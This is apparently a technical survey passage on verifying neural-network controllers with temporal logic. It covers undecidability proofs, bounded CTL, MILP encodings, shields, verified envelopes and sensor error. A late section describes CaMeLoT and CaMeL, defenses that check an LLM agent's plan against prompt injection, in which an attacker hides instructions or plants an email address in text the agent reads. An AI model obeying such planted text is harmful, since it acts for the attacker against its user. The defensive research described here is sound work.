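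None of the ten benchmarks contains a neural network. Verisig's equation for a sigmoid unit is polynomial, so in principle a user could enter a small sigmoid network as extra modes and variables. Battista and colleagues don't report trying this, and even a layer of ten units would add 20 variables, twice as many as their largest benchmark has.

VeriLHyS is also limited by its logic, LTL, which cannot express AG EF docked, the requirement that the cart can always still dock. CheckMate, an older tool that Alur and colleagues describe, checks hybrid systems against universal CTL, which excludes EF and so cannot express this requirement either.

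## What is undecidable, and what bounded CTL can check

Full CTL can express AG EF docked, but no algorithm can decide every CTL formula for every controller with ReLU units, even if the system moves only in discrete steps. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves this and identifies a part of CTL that an algorithm can decide.

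In their model, one or more ReLU networks determine an action from the state, and the environment then moves to one of at most b possible next states. This *branching factor* b is 1 for the docking cart and 2 for the slipping cart. Each next state must be a piecewise linear function of the current state and the action. A controller may use rules to switch between networks, so the model covers hybrid controllers.

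### A computer stored in two numbers

A *Turing machine* is a simple mathematical model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a symbol. For each internal state and symbol under the head, a finite table of rules specifies the symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and the next internal state. Akintunde and colleagues turn any Turing machine into a system that reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can decide halting for every Turing machine, just as none can for the two-counter programs of the previous section, so none can decide reachability for all systems built this way.

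The system has four state variables: the machine's internal state q, the symbol s under the head, and two numbers, L and R, that encode the rest of the tape. The symbols are 0, 1 and 2. The decimal digits of L are the symbols to the left of the head, and those of R are the symbols to the right, both starting with the nearest. For example, if L = 0.12, s = 1 and R = 0.21, the tape reads 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 with the head on the middle cell.

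Suppose the current rule is to write 2 and move right. The update is then

L′ = (2 + L)/10 = 0.212
s′ = the whole part of 10R = 2
R′ = 10R − s′ = 0.1.

Dividing by 10 pushes the written symbol onto L, and multiplying by 10 pops the next symbol from R. Moving left does the reverse.

The whole part of a number jumps from 1 to 2, whereas the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. The construction still works because the digits are never larger than 2. The value z = 10R is therefore always between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23, and the network's output can change in the gaps. The formula

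2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3z − 4)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3z − 1))

gives 0, 1 or 2 as required. For z = 2.1 both subtracted terms are 0, and for z = 1.2 the first is 1 and the second is 0.

The halting state has the highest number, so "halted" is a simple inequality on q. Because the system has only one run, AF halted and EF halted are equivalent, and both are true exactly when the machine halts. AG ¬halted is their negation, so safety is undecidable too.

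In this construction, the network always outputs the same action and the environment does all the computing. The network can instead do the computing, while the environment only copies the network's output into the state. The problem therefore remains undecidable even if one of the two parts is linear. It also remains undecidable if the variables are confined to a small range, since L and R are always between 0 and 0.3. The proof depends on exact real numbers, because a longer tape needs more digits.

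### Why finite abstractions can still succeed

The proof of AG ¬collision on the graph of far, docked and collision is still valid. Undecidability means no algorithm gives the right answer for every system, but one may give the right answer for many and return "unknown" or run forever on the rest. Predicate abstraction is such an algorithm, since it may return "unknown" when the graph is too coarse or run forever when refinement never ends.

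The theorem also implies that some safe systems cannot be proved safe with any finite set of linear predicates, so better refinement cannot solve the whole problem. Two searches can run side by side on a system whose weights are all rational. One looks for a violation within 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on. The other tries each finite set of linear predicates with rational coefficients in turn. Solvers can carry out each check. If every safe system had a proof from one of these sets, one of the searches would always succeed, and safety would be decidable, which contradicts the theorem.

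The theorem does not apply to systems with finitely many states, such as the planning problems used to test policy predicate abstraction. Those systems are hard to check because they have so many states.

### CTL with a step limit

*Bounded CTL* avoids undecidability by limiting how far ahead a formula can look. Its basic operators count steps:

- EXᵏ p: on at least one run, p is true after exactly k steps.
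- AXᵏ p: on every run, p is true after exactly k steps.

Akintunde and colleagues define the other operators from these:

AGᵏ p = AX¹ p ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ p
EFᵏ p = EX¹ p ∨ … ∨ EXᵏ p
AFᵏ p = AX(p ∨ AFᵏ⁻¹ p), with AF¹ p = AX p.

AFᵏ needs the nested form because different runs may reach p at different steps. Unlike in ordinary CTL, p holding in the current state does not count. From any starting distance, the original cart satisfies AF³ docked. The slipping cart satisfies EF³ docked, but it violates AFᵏ docked for every k because it may slip k times in a row.

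Atomic propositions must be strict linear inequalities, such as x > 1, because the procedure negates the formula before passing it to a solver that accepts only non-strict inequalities, such as x ≤ 1. "No collision" for the cart is x ≥ 1, which is not strict. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020), a shorter version of the same work, suggests adding a small margin, for instance by writing x > 0.999 instead. The verdict may then be wrong for systems that come within the margin.

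### Encoding a ReLU unit with a switch

The solver works on a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. MILP solvers usually look for the best solution, but here we only need to know whether any solution exists.

A ReLU unit needs one variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and acts as a switch between inactive and active. Suppose the unit's input z is between a lower bound l and an upper bound h. Its output u then satisfies

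u ≥ 0, u ≥ z, u ≤ h · δ, u ≤ z − l · (1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints give u = z. If δ = 0, the first and third give u = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. For the cart's network on distances from 0 to 10, z = 0.5x − 1 is between −1 and 4, so the last two constraints are u ≤ 4δ and u ≤ z + 1 − δ.

Correct bounds don't change which solutions exist, but their tightness strongly affects the solver's speed. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier, and then split into cases where necessary. At z = 0, for example, the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow outputs up to 0.8 with bounds of −1 and 4, and up to 80 with loose bounds of −100 and 400. The loose bounds therefore leave the solver many more false solutions to rule out. If the bounds show that z is never negative, the switch δ is unnecessary.

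### Encoding the formula

To check a formula, the procedure negates it, pushes the negation inwards and adds the constraints on the starting states. It then builds the MILP part by part:

| Part of the negated formula | What goes into the program |
|---|---|
| an inequality | the inequality itself |
| p ∧ q | the constraints for p and for q |
| p ∨ q | a switch that selects p or q |
| EX p | switches that select one of the b next states, and one copy of the constraints for p |
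| AX p | all b next states, and a copy of the constraints for p for each of them |

Any solution to the program is a counterexample to the original formula, and if there is no solution, the formula is true. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete, so it never raises a false alarm or returns "unknown", although it may take too long to be useful.

The size of the program depends on which path quantifier the negated formula uses. Negating AGᵏ safe leaves only E, because a single unsafe run is a violation. The program therefore describes one run with a b-way choice at each step, and its size grows in proportion to k · b. Negating EFᵏ goal leaves only A, because the goal is unreachable only if every run misses it. The program must therefore contain the whole tree of runs, and its size can grow in proportion to k · bᵏ. With b = 3 and k = 10, the tree has 88,572 successor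 states, whereas the safety program encodes 30 possible steps.

Written out in full, AG¹⁰ safe contains 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 single steps. The equivalent formula AX(safe ∧ AX(safe ∧ …)) contains only 10, so Akintunde and colleagues use it in their experiments.

They call this procedure *monolithic* because it builds one program. Their *compositional* procedure creates a separate program for each choice instead of using switches. A k-step safety check then produces up to bᵏ programs, one for each sequence of choices by the environment. Several processes can solve these programs in parallel, and the check can stop as soon as one process finds a violation.

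### A slippery grid

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the logic with Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a player has to cross ice without falling into a hole. Their version has nine tiles, numbered row by row from 1 to 9. The player starts on tile 1, the goal is tile 9, and tiles 3 and 7 are holes. The network chooses a direction, but the player may slide to the left or right of it instead, so b = 3. A player who moves against the edge stays put. One possible policy is:

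| Tile | Chosen direction | Possible next tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | left | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | up | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | right | 2, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 5, 6, 9 |
| 8 | right | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 | down | 8, 9 |

No row contains 3 or 7, so AGᵏ ¬hole is true for every k. The policy is safe because on every tile beside a hole the network chooses the direction away from the hole, and a slip never reverses that direction.

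The player needs at least four steps to reach tile 9, for instance by the route 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, so EF³ goal is false and EF⁴ goal is true. To refute EF³ goal, the solver has to fill in a tree of 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 successor states, none of which is the goal, and the whole tree is the counterexample. For EF⁴ goal, the tree has 120 successor states and can't be filled in without the goal, because one branch always reaches tile 9. AFᵏ goal is false for every k, because the player may slide against the edge and stay on tile 1 at every step.

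### How hard the bounded problem is

Checking bounded safety is coNP-complete. A violation consists of one starting state and one run of k steps, so it has a short description that is quick to check once found. Verifying a single call of a ReLU network is already this hard, so adding an environment and a limited number of steps does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking all of bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard, so at least as hard as checking CTL\* on a finite system. The proof translates statements about true-or-false variables, such as "for every p there is a q such that p and q differ", into bounded CTL. The environment sets one variable at each step, and once all the variables are set, the network evaluates the condition on them, which in this example is that p and q differ. "For every" becomes AX and "there is" becomes EX, so the bounded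 CTL formula is true exactly when the original statement is.

The paper also gives an upper bound of coNExpTime. The monolithic program may be exponentially large, so a proposed counterexample may take exponential time to check. The paper does not determine where the exact complexity lies between the two bounds.

### Frozen Lake and an aircraft warning system

For the Frozen Lake experiment, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Their tool, VenMAS, proved that the player avoids the holes for up to ten steps. The player could not guarantee being at the goal after any given number of steps, and the tool found counterexamples to that requirement in at most 31 seconds. The safety proofs took longer:

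| Steps | Monolithic | Compositional, sequential | Compositional, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 6 | 241 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| 8 | 3,476 s | 10.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 10 | over an hour | 111 s | 113 s |

The compositional times roughly tripled with each extra step, as expected with three possible outcomes per step. Parallel processing made no difference because simple bounds ruled out every program before it reached the solver. The monolithic procedure had to use bounds that covered all three possible next tiles at once, and these bounds became looser with every step.

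This experiment tests the tool but does not show a need for it. The player can reach only seven tiles, so the ordinary labelling algorithm would settle the question for runs of any length almost immediately.

The second experiment, on VerticalCAS, is more demanding because its state variables are real numbers. VerticalCAS advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units, and the previous advice determines which one is used. The pilot may respond to advice with a range of accelerations. To keep the branching factor finite, the researchers allowed only three values from each range, so their proofs do not cover accelerations in between.

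The other aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. The tool checks the requirement AXᵏ(more than 100 feet apart) separately for each k from 1 to 10. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the requirement held at every step. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a violation after three seconds. In the violation, the pilot starts 129 feet above the other aircraft, is told to climb each second, and does so with the weakest allowed acceleration. The vertical distance falls to 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet. A near-collision also requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally, so this is not yet one, as they are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

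The times for k = 10 depended strongly on the initial descent:

| Descent, feet per second | Monolithic | Compositional, sequential | Compositional, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 0.5 s | 170 s | 172 s |
| 39 | 68 s | 987 s | 563 s |
| 39.5 | 1,302 s | 1,855 s | 1,109 s |
| 40 | 1,761 s | 3,184 s | 2,167 s |
| 40.5 | 1,552 s | over an hour | 3,435 s |
| 43.5 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour |

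The monolithic procedure was usually fastest here. Parallel processing took little more than half the sequential time in the hard cases and gave no benefit in the easy ones. The hard cases are probably close to the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states, where bounds alone cannot determine whether a state is safe.

In the 2020 version, Akintunde and colleagues found the opposite ranking. At a descent of 19.5 feet per second and k = 6, the parallel procedure took 797 seconds and the sequential one 2,174 seconds, while the monolithic one had not finished after two hours. A year later, the monolithic procedure solved this case in 0.18 seconds. The computer and the solver were newer, but the main change was tighter bounds on the variables, which mattered far more for this problem than parallel processing.

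Every formula in these experiments quantifies over all runs and could also be expressed in bounded LTL. The compositional procedure as implemented accepts only formulas of this kind. The experiments therefore do not test how well the method handles existential formulas, which an engineer would need CTL to express and for which the encoding may grow exponentially.

### What a k-step proof leaves open

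A bounded verdict is exact for the first k steps, but it settles the corresponding unbounded formula only in some cases:

| Bounded formula | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| AGᵏ p | AG p still open | AG p is false |
| AFᵏ p | AF p is true | AF p still open |
| EFᵏ p | EF p is true | EF p still open |
| EGᵏ p | EG p still open | EG p is false |

For safety properties, the method can thus find real violations but cannot rule out violations after the step bound. For example, a cart with no stopping rule that starts at 10 and moves 0.1 closer to the wall at each step satisfies AG⁹⁰ ¬collision, then crashes on the next step. An over-approximating graph can prove that no violation ever occurs, but the violations it finds may not be real.

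A bounded check can neither prove nor refute AG EF docked. The bounded formula AGᵏ EFᵐ docked requires that from every state reached within k steps, the cart can dock within m more. If this is true, the cart may still get stuck after step k, and if it is false, the cart may still be able to dock but need more than m steps.

In a system with finitely many states, checking k steps is enough to decide safety if k is large enough, because a shortest route to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice. For real-valued systems, no general method can calculate a sufficient k from the system's description. If one existed, we could decide safety by checking that many steps, but safety is undecidable in general for these systems.

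If a task ends by itself, a bounded proof that covers the whole task is enough. The VerticalCAS proofs don't cover the whole encounter, which starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The longest check covers ten seconds. A compositional check of all 25 seconds could involve up to 3²⁵ programs, or about 847 billion.

### Agents with memory and runs of any length

The networks discussed so far choose an action from the current state alone. A controller with memory can also use earlier readings, for example to estimate speed from a series of positions. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends the approach to such controllers, including recurrent networks, which pass some of their values on to the next step. It uses LTL instead of CTL and allows several controllers, each of which may observe only part of the environment.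 Verification remains decidable for bounded formulas and undecidable for unbounded ones.

For bounded formulas they combine a fast calculation of bounds with an exact MILP. One of their examples is a small recurrent network with two inputs, a and c, each between 0 and 1. At every step the network adds ReLU(c − a) − ReLU(a + c) to its stored value and applies ReLU to the result. The value starts at 0 and must not exceed 2. Interval bounds treat the two terms as independent, so the upper bound rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps, and the third step is inconclusive because 3 exceeds the limit. The stored value is actually always 0, because ReLU(c − a) is never larger than ReLU(a + c), and the MILP can prove this. The bounds still simplify the MILP. They show that a + c is never negative, so the MILP needs no on/off variable for that ReLU.

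Hosseini and colleagues use three incomplete methods for runs of any length. The simplest checks longer and longer runs, which can refute "always safe" or prove "eventually docked". Another searches for a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat the loop forever. The test has to follow a single run, but their algorithm as printed only checks whether the sets of states reached at two different times overlap. An overlap doesn't prove that a lasso exists. For example, one docking cart may start at 6 and another may arrive there from 10, so the sets overlap even though both carts dock without returning to an earlier position.

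The third method searches for an inductive invariant by collecting all the states reached until a further step adds no new ones. On the slippery grid this happens at the fifth step, which turns the bounded safety proof into a proof for runs of any length. The method also works for the original docking cart. The starting distances are above 3 and up to 10, the first move leads to distances above 2.5 and up to 6, and the second move adds no new distances. None of these distances is a collision, so the cart is safe in runs of any length.

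Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on standard reinforcement learning problems with one or more agents. They report the first proofs of unbounded formulas for such systems. On bounded formulas, their tool was faster than earlier ones in every case, by up to a factor of ten. The search for an invariant stops after a chosen number of steps and returns "unknown". A higher limit can settle more cases, but some systems will remain unresolved at any limit because the problem is undecidable.

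## Proofs that hold whatever the network does

A model can leave the network out and treat the learned component as a *free choice*, which may pick any action at any step. The proof then depends only on the environment and the hand-written rules, and a universal formula that is true of this model is true for every network. Unlike a proof that includes the network, this one doesn't need the weights, doesn't take longer as the network grows and doesn't have to be redone after retraining.

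### The cart with a free choice

Suppose we know only that the docking cart's motor can move it by 0 to 4 at each step. While x is above 3, the network may output any u in this range. As with the output range, this allows a collision that the trained network never causes, such as from x = 3.5 with u = 4, so AG ¬collision is false.

A *shield* is a rule that replaces an action of the learned component when it would be unsafe. For the cart, we can use

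u := min(u, x − 1).

The next distance is then always at least 1. A solver confirms this by finding no solution to

3 < x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ u ≤ 4, x′ = x − min(u, x − 1), x′ < 1.

AG ¬collision therefore holds for every network. The constraints have three variables, no matter how many units the network has. The trained network never triggers the shield, because its output of 0.5x − 1 is always below x − 1.

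The free choice makes AF docked false, however, because the network may output 0 at every step and leave the cart at 10. EF docked is true because moves of 4 and 3 take the cart from 10 to 6 to 3, but this shows only that some choice of actions docks the cart. EF docked is still false for a particular network that always outputs 0, because the cart never docks in its only run from 10.

Must transitions don't solve this problem. From every distance in the outer band, some u leads to the middle band, so the free model has a must transition from the outer band to the middle one. This transition guarantees that a suitable action exists, but the network may not pick it.

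AG EF docked is also true of the free model, because the shield keeps the cart between 1 and 10 and some choice of actions docks it from anywhere in that range. The formula is false for the network that always outputs 0. The result for the free model still shows that, whichever network is used, a better controller could dock the cart from any position the network takes it to. Engineers need this property if they want a backup controller to take over.

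A "false" verdict on AG EF docked is also inconclusive for a particular network. Suppose the cart starts at 10 and its wheel jams permanently at exactly 6. The formula is false in the free model, because a network may stop the cart there. But it is true for a network that moves the cart from 10 to 6.5 and then to 3.

| Formula | Shielded cart with a free choice | Same cart with a particular network |
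|---|---|---|
| AG ¬collision | true | true |
| AF docked | false | open |
| EF docked | true | open |
| AG EF docked | true | open |

A second rule can restore AF docked by forcing the cart to make progress:

u := min(max(u, 0.5), x − 1).

The cart now moves by at least 0.5 at each step, so it docks within 14 moves with any network. But the network can no longer keep the cart still, for example while someone crosses the track. If the cart can slip, it may move less than commanded, so the proof also needs a fairness assumption.

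### Computing a shield

The cart's shield is easy to guess, but in more complicated systems an algorithm has to determine which actions are safe. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed-point calculation similar to the one for AG, but a safe state stays in the set only if it has *some* action for which *all* successors are in the set, whatever the disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

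Suppose a patch of ice at distances between 4 and 4.5 makes the cart slide by 4, whatever the controller chooses. A cart on the ice has not yet collided, but it will at the next step. The calculation removes these distances, and the shield then blocks every move onto the ice.

The result is the *maximally permissive* safe controller, which allows every action that any safe controller could take. A shield based on it overrides the network's action only when that action could lead to a state from which safety is no longer guaranteed. Corsi and colleagues then substitute the allowed action closest to the network's choice, as min(u, x − 1) does for the cart. That action is not necessarily the best one in the long run.

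Liveness requirements have no maximally permissive controller in general. A cart that must eventually dock may wait any finite number of times before it moves. A controller that allowed all these delays would have to allow waiting at every step, so it would let the cart wait forever.

### Shields that change during operation

A robot in unknown territory detects obstacles only within range of its sensors, so its safety requirement changes as it moves. In Corsi and colleagues' robot model, the shield uses information about a square around the robot. On their coarsest grid, the square has 400 cells, each of which may contain an obstacle, so preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations.

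The *dynamic shield* needs only one calculation per cell before the robot starts. During operation, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps the actions that all of them allow. Sometimes no action remains, for instance when one obstacle requires a left turn and another a right turn. The program removes such states, then any actions that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has an allowed action.

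An obstacle may also lie just outside the visible square. The shield therefore treats the edge of the square as a wall, which ensures that the robot can always stay within the area it has seen. If the shield for the new view does not cover the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the previous shield. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move.

Preparation took about three minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Corsi and colleagues tested the shields on 70 random navigation tasks with a trained controller. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, as little as a fifth of the time needed to compute a new one. A step in the robot's model lasts 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would arrive too late for a robot operating at that rate.

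The grid may also make the shield block actions that are safe for the real robot, even though the shield is maximally permissive for the grid model. The shields prevented every collision, as the proof guarantees, but the robot sometimes got stuck.

### Checking the network against a proved envelope

A shield has to run at every step, but engineers who have the network's weights can instead try to prove in advance that a shield is unnecessary. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a *control envelope*, which specifies the set of actions allowed in each state. The cart's envelope is 0 ≤ u ≤ x − 1.

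The first step is to prove that every controller within the envelope is safe. *Differential dynamic logic* describes systems as programs that may contain differential equations and free choices, and the formula [α]ψ means ψ is true after every run of the program α. The proof uses an inductive invariant, so it covers continuous motion and runs of any length. Engineers may be able to take an envelope and its proof from existing work in control theory.

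The second step involves only the network. A program turns the envelope into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and a verifier tests whether the network satisfies it wherever the invariant holds. The cart's network passes because 0 ≤ 0.5x − 1 ≤ x − 1 for every x above 3 and up to 10. A network that always outputs 4 fails at x = 3.5, although it would be safe with a shield. Zhou and Tripakis's bridge predicates divide the proof similarly, but for systems that move in discrete steps.

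Conditions from physics are often nonlinear. A car's braking distance, for example, depends on the square of its speed. The fast verifiers for neural networks accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues approximate each polynomial by linear pieces and give the verifier the resulting queries. If the verifier reports a violation, it also identifies a region where the network computes a single linear function. An SMT solver then checks the original polynomial condition on that region, with that linear function in place of the network. This makes the procedure sound and complete for ReLU networks.

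They applied the method to networks for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 45 units. Akintunde and colleagues had checked a version with smaller networks for up to ten seconds, but these proofs have no time limit. They cover another aircraft in level flight and leave out the advice "clear of conflict". The tool considered eight cases, which differ in the previous advice to the pilot:

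| Previous advice | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 21 minutes |
| do not descend | safe | 17 minutes |
| six stronger instructions to climb or descend | violations in every case | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

Violating an envelope is not necessarily dangerous, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary. But the researchers also give concrete encounters that end in a near-collision. In one, a pilot who has been climbing gets an instruction from the system to descend, and the near-collision follows six seconds later. In each of the six cases with violations, the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions where the network violates the condition. Engineers could use these regions for retraining or to decide where a fallback controller should take over. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a less complete search found violations even in the two cases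 that are safe for level flight.

Another network steered a zeppelin in random winds. It performed very well on average, but the tool proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Controllers with conditions on the plant

Shields and envelopes require a model of the plant in advance. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) derive a controller's structure from the safety requirement without such a model. They attach a condition, called a *prophecy*, to each possible output, and the controller may choose an output only if its condition is true of the plant in its current state.

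One example is a scheduler that must assign each incoming task to one of two processors without overloading either. If every task takes one step, a controller that alternates between the processors is correct, but it may fail on slower processors. A universal controller works on many plants because its conditions refer to what the processors can do next.

An earlier tool computed the exact conditions, but they were hard to read and took a lot of computation to check. The new tool, UCLearn, solves the control problem for a few sample plants and records the states in which each output is safe or unsafe. It then learns a short CTL formula that separates the two sets. For the scheduler, the formula allows a task to go to a processor that is not busy.

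A learned condition can be wrong for a new plant. Suppose the new processors signal "busy" only after an overload, when it is too late. UCLearn catches this because it model-checks each new combination of controller and plant and learns new conditions if the check fails. Here the new condition, which uses AX, allows a task to go to processor 1 if, in every next state, only an assignment to processor 2 could have caused an overload. Because of the final check, a wrongly learned formula wastes time but does not lead to an unsafe controller.

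In a test with a robot on a grid, UCLearn learned its formulas from a single 2 × 2 grid and reused them on larger ones. It was more than ten times faster than both the earlier tool and conventional controller synthesis. On a benchmark in which a controller answers requests, it was up to eight times faster than conventional synthesis. All these plants were finite models, so a plant with continuous variables would first need an abstraction.

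### Cost, permissiveness and lost liveness

The three designs suit different situations:

| | Shield | Verified envelope | Universal safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may stay unknown | the network | nothing | the plant, until deployment |
| Work before operation | find the safe actions | prove the envelope, then verify the network | learn conditions, then check each new plant |
| Work during operation | check every action | none | none, unless the plant changes |
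| Allowed actions | all that are safe in the abstract model | all within the envelope | all whose conditions are true |

A shield is the only one of the three that works with a network whose weights are secret. A verified envelope avoids delays during operation, but the network must satisfy the condition everywhere the invariant holds, even in situations that may never occur. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units, whereas the computation a shield needs does not depend on the network's size.

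All three designs enforce only safety requirements, so none of them guarantees progress. For example, a car that always brakes fully satisfies the envelope for cruise control. To prove AF docked for a particular network, we still need exact tests of that network or a rule that forces progress.

### Behavior trees that consult a network

*Behavior trees* come from video games, where they control characters, and are now also common in robotics. The leaves of a tree are conditions and actions. Other nodes determine the order in which these run, for example by trying one action after another until one succeeds. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) translates such trees into models for the model checker nuXmv. Serbinowska and Johnson used it to check several LTL properties of a model with over 100 nodes.

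A *neuro-symbolic behavior tree* is a hybrid controller in which some leaves call a neural network and the rest of the tree consists of explicit rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) introduces these trees and gives several examples, including robots in grid worlds.

A later paper, *BehaVerify* (2026), describes a more precise option than modelling the network as a free choice. The tool runs the network on every combination of input values and writes the results into a table. For the whole-number cart whose network chooses between "drive" and "sprint", the table has seven rows, one for each distance from 4 to 10, and every row contains "drive". The model with the table therefore excludes the sprint from 4 that hits the wall, which a free choice would allow.

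The table represents the network exactly, so a proof that docking remains possible applies to the trained network itself. *On Behavior Trees and their Verification* (Serbinowska, 2025) describes a version of the tool that accepts CTL formulas as well as LTL, so engineers can check requirements such as AG EF docked.

The method works with any network that the tool can run, but every input must be an integer within fixed bounds. Three inputs with 100 possible values each require a million runs, and a camera image has far too many possible values. BehaVerify can instead encode the ReLU layers as constraints, but the 2026 experiments use only tables.

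### Checking a language model's plan before it runs

A large language model is too big to encode exactly and has too many possible inputs to list in a table. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend checking its outputs independently wherever someone can specify what a correct output is. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking functions.

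Their system extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defense against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot use tools. CaMeL tracks the origin of every value and blocks forbidden tool calls as the plan runs, much like a shield.

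CaMeLoT checks the plan before calling any tool. It turns the plan, which is a program, into a finite graph whose states are points in the program. Each state's labels record which tool the plan calls there, which tools it has already called, and whether the inputs come from a trusted source. The graph omits the conditions of "if" statements and loops, so either branch may run and a loop may continue or stop at any time. It also omits the contents of values, so the proof covers anything the second model might extract. nuXmv then checks the graph against CTL formulas.

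For example, a plan may read messages, ask the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and write to that address. This violates the rule

AG(send_message → recipient_trusted),

because an attacker could have planted the address. CaMeLoT describes the violation to the first model, which writes a new plan, and the check repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Nikolaou and colleagues compare this loop to counterexample-guided refinement. It is closer to the retraining in Trainify, however, because each round changes the plan and leaves the method of abstraction unchanged.

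The first experiment compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 tasks from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for tools. The other six depend on facts unknown before the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| task completed with both systems | 42 |
| both systems blocked the plan | 17 |
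| task completed only with CaMeLoT | 9 |
| task completed only with CaMeL | 7 |
| plan allowed by both, but task not completed | 22 |

These runs contained no prompt injections, so they measure agreement between the systems, not protection against attacks. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked plans for reasons that appear only at run time. CaMeLoT can also block safe plans, because it treats every value of uncertain origin as untrusted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect such a false alarm to add little work, often a single extra round of planning, whereas CaMeL may discover a real violation only after many tool calls.

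The second experiment used seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as confirming that a computer is affected before disconnecting it. The researchers wrote seven plans that broke these rules. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what temporal logic adds but not how often such violations occur.

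CaMeLoT can also derive formulas from the user's request. The language model selects from fixed patterns, and ordinary code turns its selection into CTL. For 85 of the 97 tasks, the model identified exactly the required actions that change something, such as sending a message. For the other 12, the checker may test the plan against the wrong requirement. The patterns prevent malformed formulas. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 nano to write CTL directly, it wrote a fully usable set of formulas for only 12 tasks.

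Omitting loop conditions from the graph makes liveness harder to prove. A Python loop over a finite list always ends, but the graph contains a path that never leaves the loop, so AF done is false without a fairness assumption. The correct plan in the security experiment avoids this problem because it has no loops.

Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear temporal logic would have been enough for their examples. This is true of the seven security rules, which all concern every run and have equivalents in LTL. But one of the formulas derived from a request states that after the agent checks a bank account's transactions, it must still be able to change the password:

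AG(check_transactions → EF change_password).

Like AG EF docked, this formula has no equivalent in LTL, but its EF part has the same weakness as EF docked with a free choice of u. The graph omits the condition for changing the password, so the formula can be true even if that condition can never be met. For example, a plan that changes the password only if the number of transactions is negative would satisfy the formula.

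## Perception, arithmetic and sampled models: what a proof assumes

The safety proof for the docking cart assumes that the controller reads the distance x correctly, that the onboard network computes exactly ReLU(0.5x − 1), and that nothing except the controller's commands moves the cart. A model checker cannot detect that one of these assumptions is false, because it examines only the model.

### How far off a reading can be

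Suppose the reading is x + e, where the error e is between −ε and ε. Readings that are too large are the dangerous ones, because they make the network's move too long.

Consider first a cart whose network misreads the distance but whose stopping rule does not, for instance because a switch on the track triggers the rule. While x is above 3, the next distance is

x′ = x − (0.5(x + e) − 1) = 0.5x + 1 − 0.5e.

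If the ReLU unit is inactive, the cart stays where it is, which is safe. If it is active, the next distance is above 2.5 − 0.5ε, since x > 3 and e ≤ ε. The cart is therefore safe up to ε = 3. With ε = 3.2, a cart at 3.1 may get the reading 6.3, move by 2.15 and end at 0.95, inside the wall.

Now suppose the stopping rule uses the same faulty reading r = x + e. The cart then moves whenever r > 3, even if it has already docked. Writing x as r − e gives

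x′ = (r − e) − (0.5r − 1) = 0.5r + 1 − e > 2.5 − ε.

This is at least 1 up to ε = 1.5, half the previous limit. The bound applies to every move from every position, so it covers the whole run. With ε = 1.6, the following run ends in a collision:

| Distance | Reading | Move | Next distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| 1.45 | 3.02 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

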